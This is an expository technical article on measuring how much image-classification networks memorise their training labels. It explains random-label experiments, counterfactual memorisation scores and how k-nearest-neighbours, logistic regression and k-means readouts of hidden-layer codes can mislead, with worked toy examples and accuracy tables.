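# Measuring memorisation in a trained network with nearest-neighbour, linear and clustering readouts of its hidden layers

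## What hidden-layer codes are and what it means for a network to memorise

A neural network that classifies images processes each image through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the answer are hidden layers, and each one turns the image into a list of numbers, called the image's code at that layer. To judge how much a network has memorised of its training images, researchers leave the network unchanged, fit a simple classifier to the codes, called a readout (or a "probe" in many papers), and record how often the readout gets the labels right. Its accuracy is hard to interpret, partly because "memorised" has three different meanings in this literature and partly because the readout can memorise too.

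### From pixels to prediction

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, describes a small network that serves as the example here. It classifies photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit 50,000 of the photographs, the training set. The other 10,000, the test set, are used only to check how well the network handles new images.

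Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Zhang and colleagues cropped the central 28 × 28 pixels and standardised the values within each image, which leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers. These go to a single hidden layer of 512 units. Each unit multiplies each number by a separate weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a sum z. It outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Such a unit is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), and its output is called its activation. The 512 activations together are the image's code. The output layer computes ten weighted sums of the code, one for each class, and the network predicts the class with the largest sum.

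The hidden layer has 512 × 2,353 = 1,204,736 adjustable numbers and the output layer has 10 × 513 = 5,130, so the network has 1,209,866 in total. These numbers start at random values. Training runs through the photographs many times and, after each small batch, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, this network classified 100% of the training images and 50.51% of the test images correctly.

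Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with three hidden layers of 512 units, which gives every image three codes, one per layer. A simplified form, the binary code, records only whether each ReLU unit in a layer is on (1) or off (0), so here it is a string of 512 ones and zeros.

Three readouts are common in this field. K-nearest-neighbours stores the training codes with their labels, finds the K stored codes closest to a new one, and assigns the new code their most common label. Logistic regression computes one weighted sum of the code per class, as the network's own output layer does, but with freshly fitted weights. K-means sorts the codes into a chosen number of clusters without using labels, and each cluster can then be given the most common label among its members.

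### Fitting random labels

Memorising, in the oldest sense used here, means fitting labels that are unrelated to the images. Zhang and colleagues adapted a randomisation test from statistics. They replaced every training label with a class drawn at random, kept these labels fixed throughout training, and left the images, architecture and training settings unchanged. No rule connects the random labels to the images, so a network can get them right only by storing them.

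The 512-unit network fitted 99.34% of the random labels, and a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, fitted all of them. On test images the two scored 10.61% and 9.78%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. Networks fitted random labels even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with noise. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept a small AlexNet (another convolutional network) from fitting random labels, but did not stop Inception or the plain networks. These results were hard to reconcile with the theory of the time, which explained good test accuracy by limits on what a model can fit.

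Most later experiments randomise only some of the labels. The corruption degree p is the probability that a training label is replaced by one drawn at random from all classes. The draw sometimes returns the old label, so with K classes the expected share of changed labels is p − p/K. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that with ten classes a corruption degree of 40% changes 36% of the labels, and even 100% leaves a tenth of them correct. An example's given label is the one it carried in training, which may differ from its true label. Zhang and colleagues found that networks fitted the given labels perfectly at every corruption degree, while the error on test images rose steadily towards 90%. From here on, label memorisation means fitting given labels that cannot be predicted from the other data.

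Memorising the training labels barely constrains how a network classifies other images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels from different starting weights. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on, and their predictions for a given image were spread evenly over the classes. Networks trained on true labels agreed on both sets. However, a network does not memorise each label independently of the others. With batch size and learning rate held fixed, Attri and Guth's fitted curve implies that reaching 95% training accuracy takes about 59 presentations of each image when there are 3,125 images, but only about 36 when there are 50,000, the full training set. They do not know why fewer presentations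 are needed with the larger set.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Random labels are an artificial case, and in ordinary data nobody knows in advance which labels the network had to store. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a definition that works for any single example. Let S be the training set, xᵢ an image in it, yᵢ its given label, and h the network that training produces. Then

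mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. The score measures how much more often the network predicts an example's given label when that example is in the training set than when it is left out.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a photograph of a truck is labelled "frog". All 100 networks trained with it answer "frog", as do 2 of 100 trained without it, so its score is 1.00 − 0.02 = 0.98. A correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary truck might get 100 correct answers from the networks trained with it and 97 from those trained without it, for a score of 0.03. A correctly labelled photograph of a truck from below might get 100 and 35, for a score of 0.65. A high score therefore means that networks often fail to predict the label unless they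 are trained on that photograph, and the label may well be correct.

Feldman argues that a good classifier may need to memorise such examples. A class is a mixture of many kinds of image, and some kinds appear in the training set only once. No learner can tell from one instance whether it belongs to a rare kind that will appear again or is an outlier that will not, so it has to fit both or lose accuracy on the rare kinds. In a numerical example with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 samples and frequencies that fall off as 1/rank, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them has an error roughly 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

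Computing the scores by the definition is hopeless. For 50,000 examples and a standard deviation below 0.1 it would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a cheaper way:

1. Draw many random subsets, each with 70% of the training set.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each example, compare how often it gets its given label from the networks whose subset contained it and from those whose subset did not.

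Each run contributes to the estimate for every example. With 4,000 runs, the number used for CIFAR-100 (a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10), an example is in about 2,800 subsets and missing from about 1,200. The bound on the expected squared error is about 1/1,200 + 1/2,800 ≈ 0.0012, which gives a typical error of at most 0.035. Larger subsets would be closer to the full training set but would leave too few networks trained without a given example.

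The estimate describes a training procedure, averaged over thousands of networks each trained on 70% of the data, rather than any single network. It also misses some memorisation. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that two near-identical images, unlike anything else in the data, both get low scores even if the network has memorised them, because a network trained without one can still learn its label from the other. Most projects also cannot train thousands of networks. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses the published Feldman–Zhang scores as its benchmark instead of computing new ones, while *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) removes only the hardest 5% of training samples and leaves the rest out of the analysis.

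### Details beyond the class

A network can also retain details of an individual image that no class label covers. Self-supervised networks train without labels, typically by giving similar codes to different crops of the same picture. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) looked for such details in these networks. They trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet and set a third part aside. They cut a piece of background containing none of the main object from one of the first network's training images. They then found the images in the third part whose codes were nearest to the code of that piece, and used the most common class among them as a guess at the missing object.

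Some of these guesses succeed without any memory of the image, since a basketball player in the background makes a basketball likely. The second network was not trained on the image, so its success rate shows how often such general associations are enough. For VICReg, one of the self-supervised methods tested, only the first network revealed the object in more than 15% of its training images after 1,000 passes through the data. Only the second network succeeded in under 5%, which Meehan and colleagues attribute to chance. They conclude that the first network had memorised at least 10% of its training images in this way.

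The retained detail could be finer than any label. ImageNet has one class for badgers, yet background pieces from photographs of European and American badgers each retrieved other badgers of the same species. *Captured by Captions* (2025) studies memorisation in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. It measures memorisation directly on the model's output codes, on the grounds that matching objects misses spatial relationships and visual patterns.

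### Why the gap between training and test accuracy falls short

The obvious measure of memorisation is the network's training accuracy minus its test accuracy, and it comes closest to counterfactual memorisation. Feldman showed that the average counterfactual memorisation score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, provided the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. (The two error terms are in the wrong order in the printed lemma, but the result is correct in the paper's introduction.) For the 512-unit network above, the gap of 49.5 points suggests an average score of about 0.5. But a network that completely memorised half its labels would have the same average as one with a score of about 0.5 on every example, and the average doesn't show which images were memorised.

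With corrupted labels the condition fails, because training accuracy is measured against the given labels and test accuracy against the true ones. With ten classes and a corruption degree of 40%, a network could fit every given label and still classify every new image correctly. Both accuracies would be 100% and the gap zero, although the network had memorised the 36% of labels that are false. If the test labels had the same corruption, test accuracy would be 64% and the gap 36 points, as Feldman's result requires. Real networks lose test accuracy when they fit false labels, so their gap reflects both how much they memorise labels and how much this harms their other predictions.

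The gap between training and test accuracy doesn't measure memorised details beyond the class, because accuracy depends only on whether the class is right. A self-supervised network has no classification accuracy of its own, so the nearest substitute is the gap of a linear readout fitted to its codes. As training went from 250 to 1,000 passes through the data, Meehan and colleagues' memorisation score rose from under 10% to over 30%, while the readout's gap changed by only a few percent. A larger training set cut the gap by more than half but left the score roughly unchanged.

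Output accuracy also doesn't show where in the network the memorised labels are stored, or what other information the layers keep. Ketha and Ramaswamy ask whether training on false labels makes the codes in every layer useless for telling the true classes apart, or whether some layers keep that information and the output layer fails to use it. Training and test accuracy could be the same in either case. Ketha and Ramaswamy quote Alain and Bengio, who had earlier used linear readouts on intermediate layers, as expecting such measurements to be "entirely meaningless" for a network that fits random labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy's own experiments suggest that the layers do keep information about the true classes.

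An experiment by Feldman and Zhang gives direct evidence that the codes matter. To save time, they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its last hidden layer's codes, and refitted only a linear readout on each 70% subset. With this method, 38 training examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. Because the frozen codes came from a network trained on every example, they already placed atypical examples near others with the same label. The readout could therefore classify an example correctly without being trained on its label, which means most of the memorisation had taken place before the output layer.

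### The readout's own memory

In that experiment the readout had little left to store, but in others it can store all the labels itself. For example, when K-nearest-neighbours with K = 1 is tested on the training codes it has stored, each code is its own nearest neighbour. The readout therefore returns every label correctly, true or random, as long as no two images with different labels share a code. It would do the same with the codes of an untrained network.

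Logistic regression can memorise only a limited number of arbitrary labels, and the limit depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues note that a linear model can fit any labels if it has at least as many inputs as there are examples and the examples are linearly independent. A 512-number code is therefore long enough for a linear readout to fit arbitrary labels on 500 images, whatever the network has learned, but this guarantee does not extend to 50,000 images. K-means with ten clusters can assign only ten labels, so it can store very little about individual images.

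A readout with too small a memory can score low even when the codes hold enough information to tell every image apart. Becker and colleagues trained readouts to predict random labels attached to correctly labelled images. A small readout succeeded only on small subsets of CIFAR-100, whereas a larger one recovered every label on the full set.

A readout's accuracy on training examples therefore reflects both what the network stored in its codes and what the readout stored when it was fitted to them. Separating the two requires knowing which labels and examples the accuracy refers to, as well as the untrained baseline, which is the same readout's accuracy on the same architecture with its random starting weights.

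## Extracting the codes and fitting the three readouts

Before fitting any readout, a researcher runs every image through the trained network and stores its codes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) set the pattern for this kind of measurement by fitting a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer. Alain and Bengio blocked the training signal from passing back from the probes into the network's weights, so that the measurement would not alter the network. Fitting the readouts to stored codes also leaves the network unchanged. The choices made in extracting the codes and fitting the readouts can each change the measured accuracy, sometimes by a lot.

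### From images to codes

The first step is to switch the network from training mode to evaluation mode, because two common components, dropout and batch normalisation, work differently in each. In training mode, dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero, and batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using the mean and spread of the current batch. An image's code would therefore vary from one pass to the next and depend on which other images were in the batch. In evaluation mode, dropout leaves all activations in place, and batch normalisation uses stored averages instead.

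Augmentation (the random crops, flips and colour changes often applied to training images) should also be off. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) resizes each image and cuts out its centre, as is typical. Each image then has one reproducible code. However, a network trained on random crops may never have received this exact central crop, in which case the "training example" is only very similar to its training inputs. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) turned augmentation off during training too, because it could affect some images more than others.

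The next step is to choose which layers to read, because the result at a single layer is a poor guide to the network as a whole. Alain and Bengio fitted linear readouts throughout ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The readouts' error on held-out validation images fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth.

The position of the readout within a layer matters too. Baldock and colleagues measured K-nearest-neighbours accuracy after every operation in two kinds of network. Accuracy was lowest at the ReLU outputs and highest just before the ReLU, plausibly because a ReLU turns every negative value into zero and so erases the differences between them. Baldock and colleagues put their readouts before the ReLU. Either position is defensible, but mixing the two would make some layers look worse than others only because of where the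 readout was placed.

Transformers offer more positions from which to extract codes. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (patches of an image or fragments of text) and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. Each layer contains several modules, such as normalisation steps and a small feed-forward network. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 144,000 linear readouts to the outputs of eight modules per layer, in 15 vision models and nine language models. Their baseline was the final layer's output, the usual choice. In the vision models, the activations inside the feed-forward network gave the best accuracy for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, while the layer's own output was best for 5.9%. The best position gained up to 10 percentage points over the baseline.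 In the language models, the second normalisation step, taken 60% of the way through the network, gained 2.4 points on average.

Odonnat and colleagues call the gain at the best position an "oracle" gain because they need the test accuracies to find that position. Any report of a network's best layer is also too optimistic unless the researchers picked the layer using separate images. These experiments also tested how well codes transfer to new datasets, so they do not show where a network stores its own training labels. When Odonnat and colleagues trained a model further on the new dataset, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer and the middle layers lost their advantage.

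A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each channel, but a readout takes a single list. Flattening the grids into a list keeps every number, while pooling averages each channel over its grid and so discards where in the image a feature occurred. One of the middle blocks of ResNet-50 outputs 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 numbers per image, and pooling reduces them to 1,024. A linear readout for ImageNet's 1,000 classes then has about 1 million weights instead of about 200 million. Alain and Bengio pooled the ResNet-50 codes. For Inception v3, whose first layers output a few million numbers, they used a fixed random subset. They shrank the codes because a single readout could otherwise take up gigabytes, and because a readout with that many inputs could overfit.

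Ketha and Ramaswamy used layer outputs in ResNet-18 that ranged from 16,384 numbers in the early layers to 512 in the last. With ten classes, a linear readout has 163,850 parameters at the early layers and 5,130 at the last, so comparing these layers also means comparing readouts of different sizes.

In a transformer, the equivalent choice is which tokens to use. Many vision transformers have an extra token, called CLS, that represents the whole image. Odonnat and colleagues excluded CLS and other special tokens and averaged the rest, because some of their models have no CLS. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) joins the CLS tokens of the last four layers for a small model, and joins CLS to the average patch for a larger one. According to *Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization* (2026), the best choice is usually the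 kind of token that the training objective was applied to. An exception is iBOT, which depends heavily on CLS for classification although it was trained to fill in masked patches.

The last step is to normalise the codes, commonly in one of two ways. Standardising subtracts each unit's mean over the training codes and divides by its standard deviation, so that units with large values do not dominate the distances. Length normalisation divides each code by its own length, which keeps only its direction. For codes a and b of length 1, the squared distance is ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically. For logistic regression, standardising does not change which labels a straight boundary can fit, but it makes fitting faster and changes how a penalty on the weights affects each unit. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026) normalises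 lengths for K-nearest-neighbours but does not normalise the codes for the linear readout, while *Masked Swingers* (2026) standardises and then normalises lengths for K-nearest-neighbours.

### K-nearest-neighbours

K-nearest-neighbours has no fitting stage. It stores the training codes h₁, …, hₙ with their labels y₁, …, yₙ, and as *Exploring Privacy Preservation in Outsourced K-Nearest Neighbors with Multiple Data Owners* (2015) points out, all the computation happens when a new code h arrives:

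1. Compute the distance from h to every stored code.
2. Take the k nearest codes, N(h).
3. Predict the class c with the most votes, Σ 1[yᵢ = c], summed over the codes in N(h).

The term 1[yᵢ = c] is 1 if the label matches and 0 otherwise. Some versions give closer neighbours more weight. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders* weights each vote by exp(s/0.07), where s is the cosine similarity. A neighbour with similarity 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with similarity 0.8, so the effective number of voters can be much smaller than k.

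Published studies of memorisation use different values of k. Ketha and Ramaswamy used 5. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, used 20. Baldock and colleagues used 30, as did Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*. Baldock and colleagues found that, for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, accuracies with k = 3, 10 and 30 differed no more than accuracies from different random starting weights. However, Kanagawa (2024), in *Fast Computation of Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for k-NN Regression*, argues against fixing a value such as k = 5 in advance. In theory, k has to grow with the number of examples for the predictions to converge on the right answer.

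With false labels, k matters much more. At a corruption degree of 40% with ten classes, 64% of the labels are true. Suppose the codes nearest a new image all come from images of its true class. Its nearest neighbour then has the true label 64% of the time, while a vote among five neighbours is right about 91% of the time and a vote among 20 more than 99%. The codes are the same in all three cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the voting.

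Trying several values of k and reporting the best result can also inflate the accuracy. *Masked Swingers* chooses k and the vote weighting on the same images it reports results for, though it does this identically for every model. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) avoids the problem by storing 80% of the training set and choosing settings on the other 20%. Its main score is recall at k, which counts a success if any of the k neighbours has the right label. This happens much more easily than the right label winning a vote. With ten equally common classes and codes unrelated to the labels, recall at k = 20 would be 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

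### A training image as its own neighbour

With k = 1, each training image's nearest neighbour is its own stored code, so training accuracy against the given labels is 100% whatever the network learned, unless images with different labels have identical codes.

A larger k reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because the image's own label is still one of the k votes. Suppose the labels are drawn at random from ten equally common classes, independently of the codes. The image's own label is then as likely to match the winner as any other label in the vote, so its chance of matching equals the winner's average share of the votes. With k = 5, the most common label gets 1.79 votes on average, so training accuracy is about 36%. It falls to about 22% with k = 20 and 20% with k = 30, but accuracy on new images would be 10%. A gap between training and test accuracy can therefore appear even if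 the network has memorised nothing.

The remedy is to leave each training image out of its own vote. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) describes this leave-one-out estimate as reasonably simple for K-nearest-neighbours, since there is no model to refit. Kanagawa gives a shortcut, which is to find the k + 1 nearest stored codes and drop the first, which should be the image's own. This can fail when codes are identical, because the search may put a duplicate first. In Kanagawa's tests on data with many duplicates, the shortcut overestimated the error for small k. Removing the image by its index in the stored codes, rather than by its rank among the neighbours, avoids this problem. Duplicates are more likely with short or binary codes.

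Leaving an image out keeps its label from the readout, but the network has already been trained on that label. If leave-one-out accuracy on random labels is well above chance, images that share a random label must lie close together, and the network can only have learned this grouping from the labels.

### Logistic regression

Alain and Bengio's probe is a logistic regression. It gives each class c a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, and turns the weighted sums into probabilities with the softmax function:

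P(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

The readout predicts the class with the highest probability. Between any two classes, the boundary is the set of codes where the two weighted sums are equal, which is a straight line for codes of two numbers and a flat surface for longer ones. Fitting means choosing the weights that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the readout gives the training labels low probabilities. The second is an optional penalty on the squares of all the weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ.

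This function is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. With a penalty, everyone who uses the same codes and the same λ should reach the same predictions. Without a penalty, there may be no minimum. If a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, doubling all the weights leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the predictions more confident, which lowers the loss. The weights would therefore keep growing, and the result depends on when the fitting stops.

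Researchers use different rules for when to stop fitting. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio used early stopping, which ends the fitting when the error on a separate validation set (here 10,000 images) stops improving. Ketha and Ramaswamy ran 20 passes through the data. *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* ran 100 passes with no penalty and reported the result from the last one.

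The right penalty and training time depend on what the readout is meant to measure. If the aim is to measure how many of the given labels a straight boundary can fit, the readout needs little or no penalty and enough time to converge. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the fitting was unfinished. A penalty or early stopping helps when measuring how much a code reveals about the true classes, because it discourages the readout from fitting isolated false labels. However, if the validation images used to choose the penalty or stopping point have true labels rather than corrupted ones, the readout gains information that the network never had.

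Alain and Bengio also fitted readouts to the MNIST network before training. Random weights alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. Without this baseline, a reader might credit the low error to training.

### K-means and the naming of clusters

To form its K clusters, K-means starts with K centres, often chosen at random from the codes, and repeats two steps:

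1. Assign each code to the nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the codes assigned to it.

The procedure stops when no code changes cluster. It always ends, because neither step can increase the total squared distance from the codes to their centres, but a bad choice of starting centres can lead to poor clusters. The usual precaution is to run it several times from different starting centres and keep the run with the smallest total distance. Keeping the run with the highest accuracy would let the labels influence the clustering.

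The clusters need class labels before we can compute their accuracy. A majority vote gives each cluster the most common label among its members, so two clusters may share a label and some classes may have no cluster. One-to-one matching assigns each label to at most one cluster, using the pairing that classifies the most images correctly. Its accuracy on the images used for labelling cannot exceed that of the majority vote, and is lower when a class is split between clusters.

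Majority-vote accuracy rises by chance as K grows. If 50,000 images have random labels from ten classes, ten equal clusters score about 11% against those labels and 1,000 clusters score about 17%. With one cluster per image the score is 100%, because each image supplies its own label, as in the self-neighbour error.

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, used a third method. They set K to the number of classes, computed an accuracy for every pair of cluster and label, and took the highest as the accuracy of K-means. (They count 90 pairs, but ten clusters and ten labels make 100.) Some of the accuracies they report are above 99%. One cluster out of ten could not contain that share of all the images, so the accuracy is presumably the share of the cluster's images that have the chosen label. If so, the method scores only the purest of the ten clusters,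 and its results are not comparable with those of the other two methods.

K-means accuracies also depend on the number of classes. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (2022) reports clustering accuracy for codes from DINO, a self-supervised vision model, on random subsets of ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 91.3% with 50 classes, 88.0% with 100 and 83.1% with 200. For SwAV, an earlier self-supervised method, it fell from 81.6% with 50 classes to 59.2% with 200.

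### Six images scored by hand

An invented example shows how the three readouts treat a false label. A network maps each of six training images to a code of two numbers. Image C shows a frog but is labelled "truck".

| Image | Code | True label | Given label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | frog | frog |
| B | (1, 2) | frog | frog |
| C | (3, 1) | frog | truck |
| D | (6, 6) | truck | truck |
| E | (6, 7) | truck | truck |
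| F | (8, 6) | truck | truck |

The k-nearest-neighbours readout, with ordinary distance, k = 1 and each image's own code included, assigns every image its given label. When each image's own code is left out, C's nearest neighbour is A, at distance 2, so the readout labels C a frog, which is its true label but not its given one. The other five images each have a nearest neighbour with the same label as their own.

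With k = 3 and the image's own code included, A and B outvote C's false label. Leaving the image out makes the result worse at this k, because each frog has only two other frogs as possible neighbours. A's neighbours are B, C and D, whose given labels are frog, truck and truck, so the readout labels A a truck, and the same happens to B. A k that is too large for the class can therefore cause errors itself. The choice of distance also matters, because the codes of A and D point in exactly the same direction, so with cosine distance the nearest neighbour of A, a frog, would be D, a truck.

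*Logistic regression.* A straight boundary can fit every given label, including the false one, because the vertical line where the first number equals 2 separates A and B from the other four images. With two classes, the softmax reduces to P(truck) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and this boundary corresponds to z = m × (first number − 2) for any positive m. The average cross-entropy is about 0.16 for m = 1 and about 0.00002 for m = 10. It keeps falling as m grows because the line separates the two classes.

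The result depends on which image has the false label. If A were the mislabelled frog instead of C, logistic regression would get at most five of the six given labels right. The segment from A to D crosses the segment from B to C, so no straight line has A and D on one side and B and C on the other.

*K-means.* Suppose K = 2 and the starting centres are the codes of A and B, a poor choice. The first assignment puts A and C in one cluster and B, D, E and F in the other. The centres move to (2, 1) and (5.25, 5.25). B is now closer to the first centre, so it changes cluster. The centres move to about (1.67, 1.33) and (6.67, 6.33), and nothing changes after that. The final clusters are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, which both majority voting and one-to-one matching name "frog" and "truck" respectively. The method of He and colleagues would report 100% against the given labels, based on the second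 cluster alone.

With K = 3, two arrangements have the same total squared distance, and one puts C in its own cluster. Majority voting then labels that cluster "truck", which fits C's false label. One-to-one matching has no label left for that cluster, so C counts as an error.

| Readout | Correct against given labels | Correct against true labels |
|---|---|---|
| K-nearest-neighbours, k = 1, own code included | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
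| K-nearest-neighbours, k = 1, own code left out | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| K-nearest-neighbours, k = 3, own code included | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| K-nearest-neighbours, k = 3, own code left out | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| K-means, K = 2, either naming | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| K-means, K = 3, C alone, majority vote | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| K-means, K = 3, C alone, one-to-one matching | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

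In this layer the network leaves C among the frogs, so the arrangement of the codes does not reflect the false label. The three readouts score six out of six against the given labels only because the readouts themselves stored those labels. If the network had moved C among the trucks, say to (7, 5), then K-nearest-neighbours with k = 1 and K-means with K = 2 would both match all six given labels, even with each image left out of its own vote. Readouts that cannot store an individual image's label therefore give better evidence that the network has memorised it.

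The readouts also differ on new images. Suppose the network maps a new photograph of a frog to the code (3, 2). Its nearest neighbour is C, so K-nearest-neighbours with k = 1 labels it a truck, as does logistic regression with the boundary above. K-nearest-neighbours with k = 3 and K-means with K = 2 both label it a frog.

### Why readouts disagree, and what they cost

K-nearest-neighbours depends only on small neighbourhoods, so a class can be scattered over the code space in dozens of separate clumps and still get a high score, provided each clump is pure. Logistic regression scores well only if flat boundaries separate the classes, but each class can be stretched or spread out in any way within its boundaries. K-means is the strictest of the three, since each class has to form a compact group well separated from the others.

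In the last hidden layer of a well-trained network, the choice between nearest-neighbour and linear readouts often makes little difference. Cohen and colleagues tested K-nearest-neighbours, logistic regression and a support vector machine (another linear classifier) on three architectures and three image collections, and each reached about the same test accuracy as the network itself. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026), which deals with photographs of skin conditions, reports the same trends for K-nearest-neighbours and logistic regression. On networks trained with corrupted labels, Ketha and Ramaswamy found broadly similar accuracies overall, but the best readout varied from layer to layer.

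High K-nearest-neighbours accuracy and low K-means accuracy on the same codes suggests that the classes are locally pure but split up or irregular in shape. He and colleagues found this pattern in the binary codes of DenseNet-28, a convolutional network trained on MNIST, where K-nearest-neighbours scored 98.59% and K-means 69.87%. Their method for naming clusters appears to score only the purest cluster, so the clusters as a whole may match the digits even less well.

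Logistic regression can do much better than K-nearest-neighbours when a few units carry the class information and hundreds of others vary for unrelated reasons. It can give the irrelevant units small weights, whereas an ordinary distance counts every unit. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced the DINO training method and compared a vision transformer with ResNet-50, both trained with it. The transformer's advantage was much larger under K-nearest-neighbours than under a linear readout. The ranking of networks may therefore depend on the readout.

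Conversely, K-nearest-neighbours does better than the linear readout when no flat boundary separates the classes. If frogs occupy two opposite corners of a square and trucks the other two, every image can have neighbours of its own class, but a straight line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly.

The three readouts also need different amounts of computation. With 50,000 stored codes of 512 numbers, K-nearest-neighbours needs about 25.6 million multiplications to classify one image, and about 256 billion for a test set of 10,000. Logistic regression with ten classes needs roughly 10 billion for 20 passes of fitting, then 5,120 per image. K-means with ten clusters needs about 256 million for each round of assignments, then 5,120 for each new image. Ketha and Ramaswamy found K-nearest-neighbours more computationally demanding than logistic regression in every network they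 compared. A flattened early layer with 16,384 numbers per code makes every count above 32 times larger and increases the size of the stored codes from about 100 megabytes to 3.3 gigabytes.

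## Comparing training and test accuracy

A readout's accuracy depends on the labels used to fit it, the labels used to score it, and whether it is scored on training or test images. When some training labels are false, these choices give several different accuracies, which papers often report under similar names. Ketha and Ramaswamy, for example, fit a readout on given labels and report its accuracy on training images against given labels, on the same images against true labels, and on test images. They then fit a second readout on true labels.

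### Six accuracies

The table lists the six combinations. Test images have true labels throughout.

| Fitted on | Scored on | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given labels | Training images, given labels | The codes and the readout together reproduce the labels, but either may have stored them | This readout could not fit the labels; the network may still have memorised them |
| Given labels | Training images, true labels | The readout overrides most false labels, so most images lie near others of their true class | The codes mix up the true classes, or the readout stored the false labels |
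| Given labels | Test images | The codes separate the true classes well enough to survive false labels in the fitting, though training may not be the cause | The codes lack class information, or false labels misled the readout |
| True labels | Training images, given labels | Most given labels are true; says little about memorisation unless the false labels are counted separately | Many given labels are false, or the readout fits poorly |
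| True labels | Training images, true labels | The readout can separate the true classes, possibly by storing individual images | The classes are not separable in the way this readout requires |
| True labels | Test images | The codes contain class information that a readout can find with correct labels | This readout cannot find the information; another might |

None of the six measures label memorisation by itself. The first comes closest, but it counts correctly labelled images, which a readout can get right by recognising the class. It also includes whatever the readout itself stored.

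### Counting the false labels

Suppose a network is trained on 50,000 images in ten classes with a corruption degree of 40%, so that 36% of the labels (18,000) are false. A readout fitted on the given labels makes these predictions for the training images:

| Training images | Number | Matches given label | Matches true label | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 32,000 | 30,400 | 30,400 | 1,600 |
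| Falsely labelled | 18,000 | 5,400 | 11,700 | 900 |
| All | 50,000 | 35,800 (71.6%) | 42,100 (84.2%) | 2,500 |

The readout's accuracy is 71.6% against the given labels and 84.2% against the true labels. Only the 5,400 matches with false labels, 30% of the falsely labelled images, are relevant to label memorisation. The overall accuracy does not determine this rate, because a readout that was right on all 32,000 correctly labelled images and matched only 3,800 false labels (21%) would also score 71.6%.

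Some of the 5,400 matches are coincidences. A false label is equally likely to be any of the nine wrong classes, so a readout whose predictions don't depend on that label will match it in one ninth of the cases where it misses the true class. If the readout's test accuracy is a, it should match false labels at a rate of (1 − a)/9, which is 2% for a test accuracy of 82%.

Test images provide a direct check. After fitting, the researcher gives each of 10,000 test images a false label by the same rule and counts how often the readout predicts it. About 200 matches, or 2%, would be expected. The same rate accounts for about 360 of the 5,400 matches on training images, and the other 5,040 need another explanation. This check is also safer than the formula when false labels are not uniform. If annotators often call cats dogs, a readout may make the same mistake on images whose labels were not used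 to fit it or train the network.

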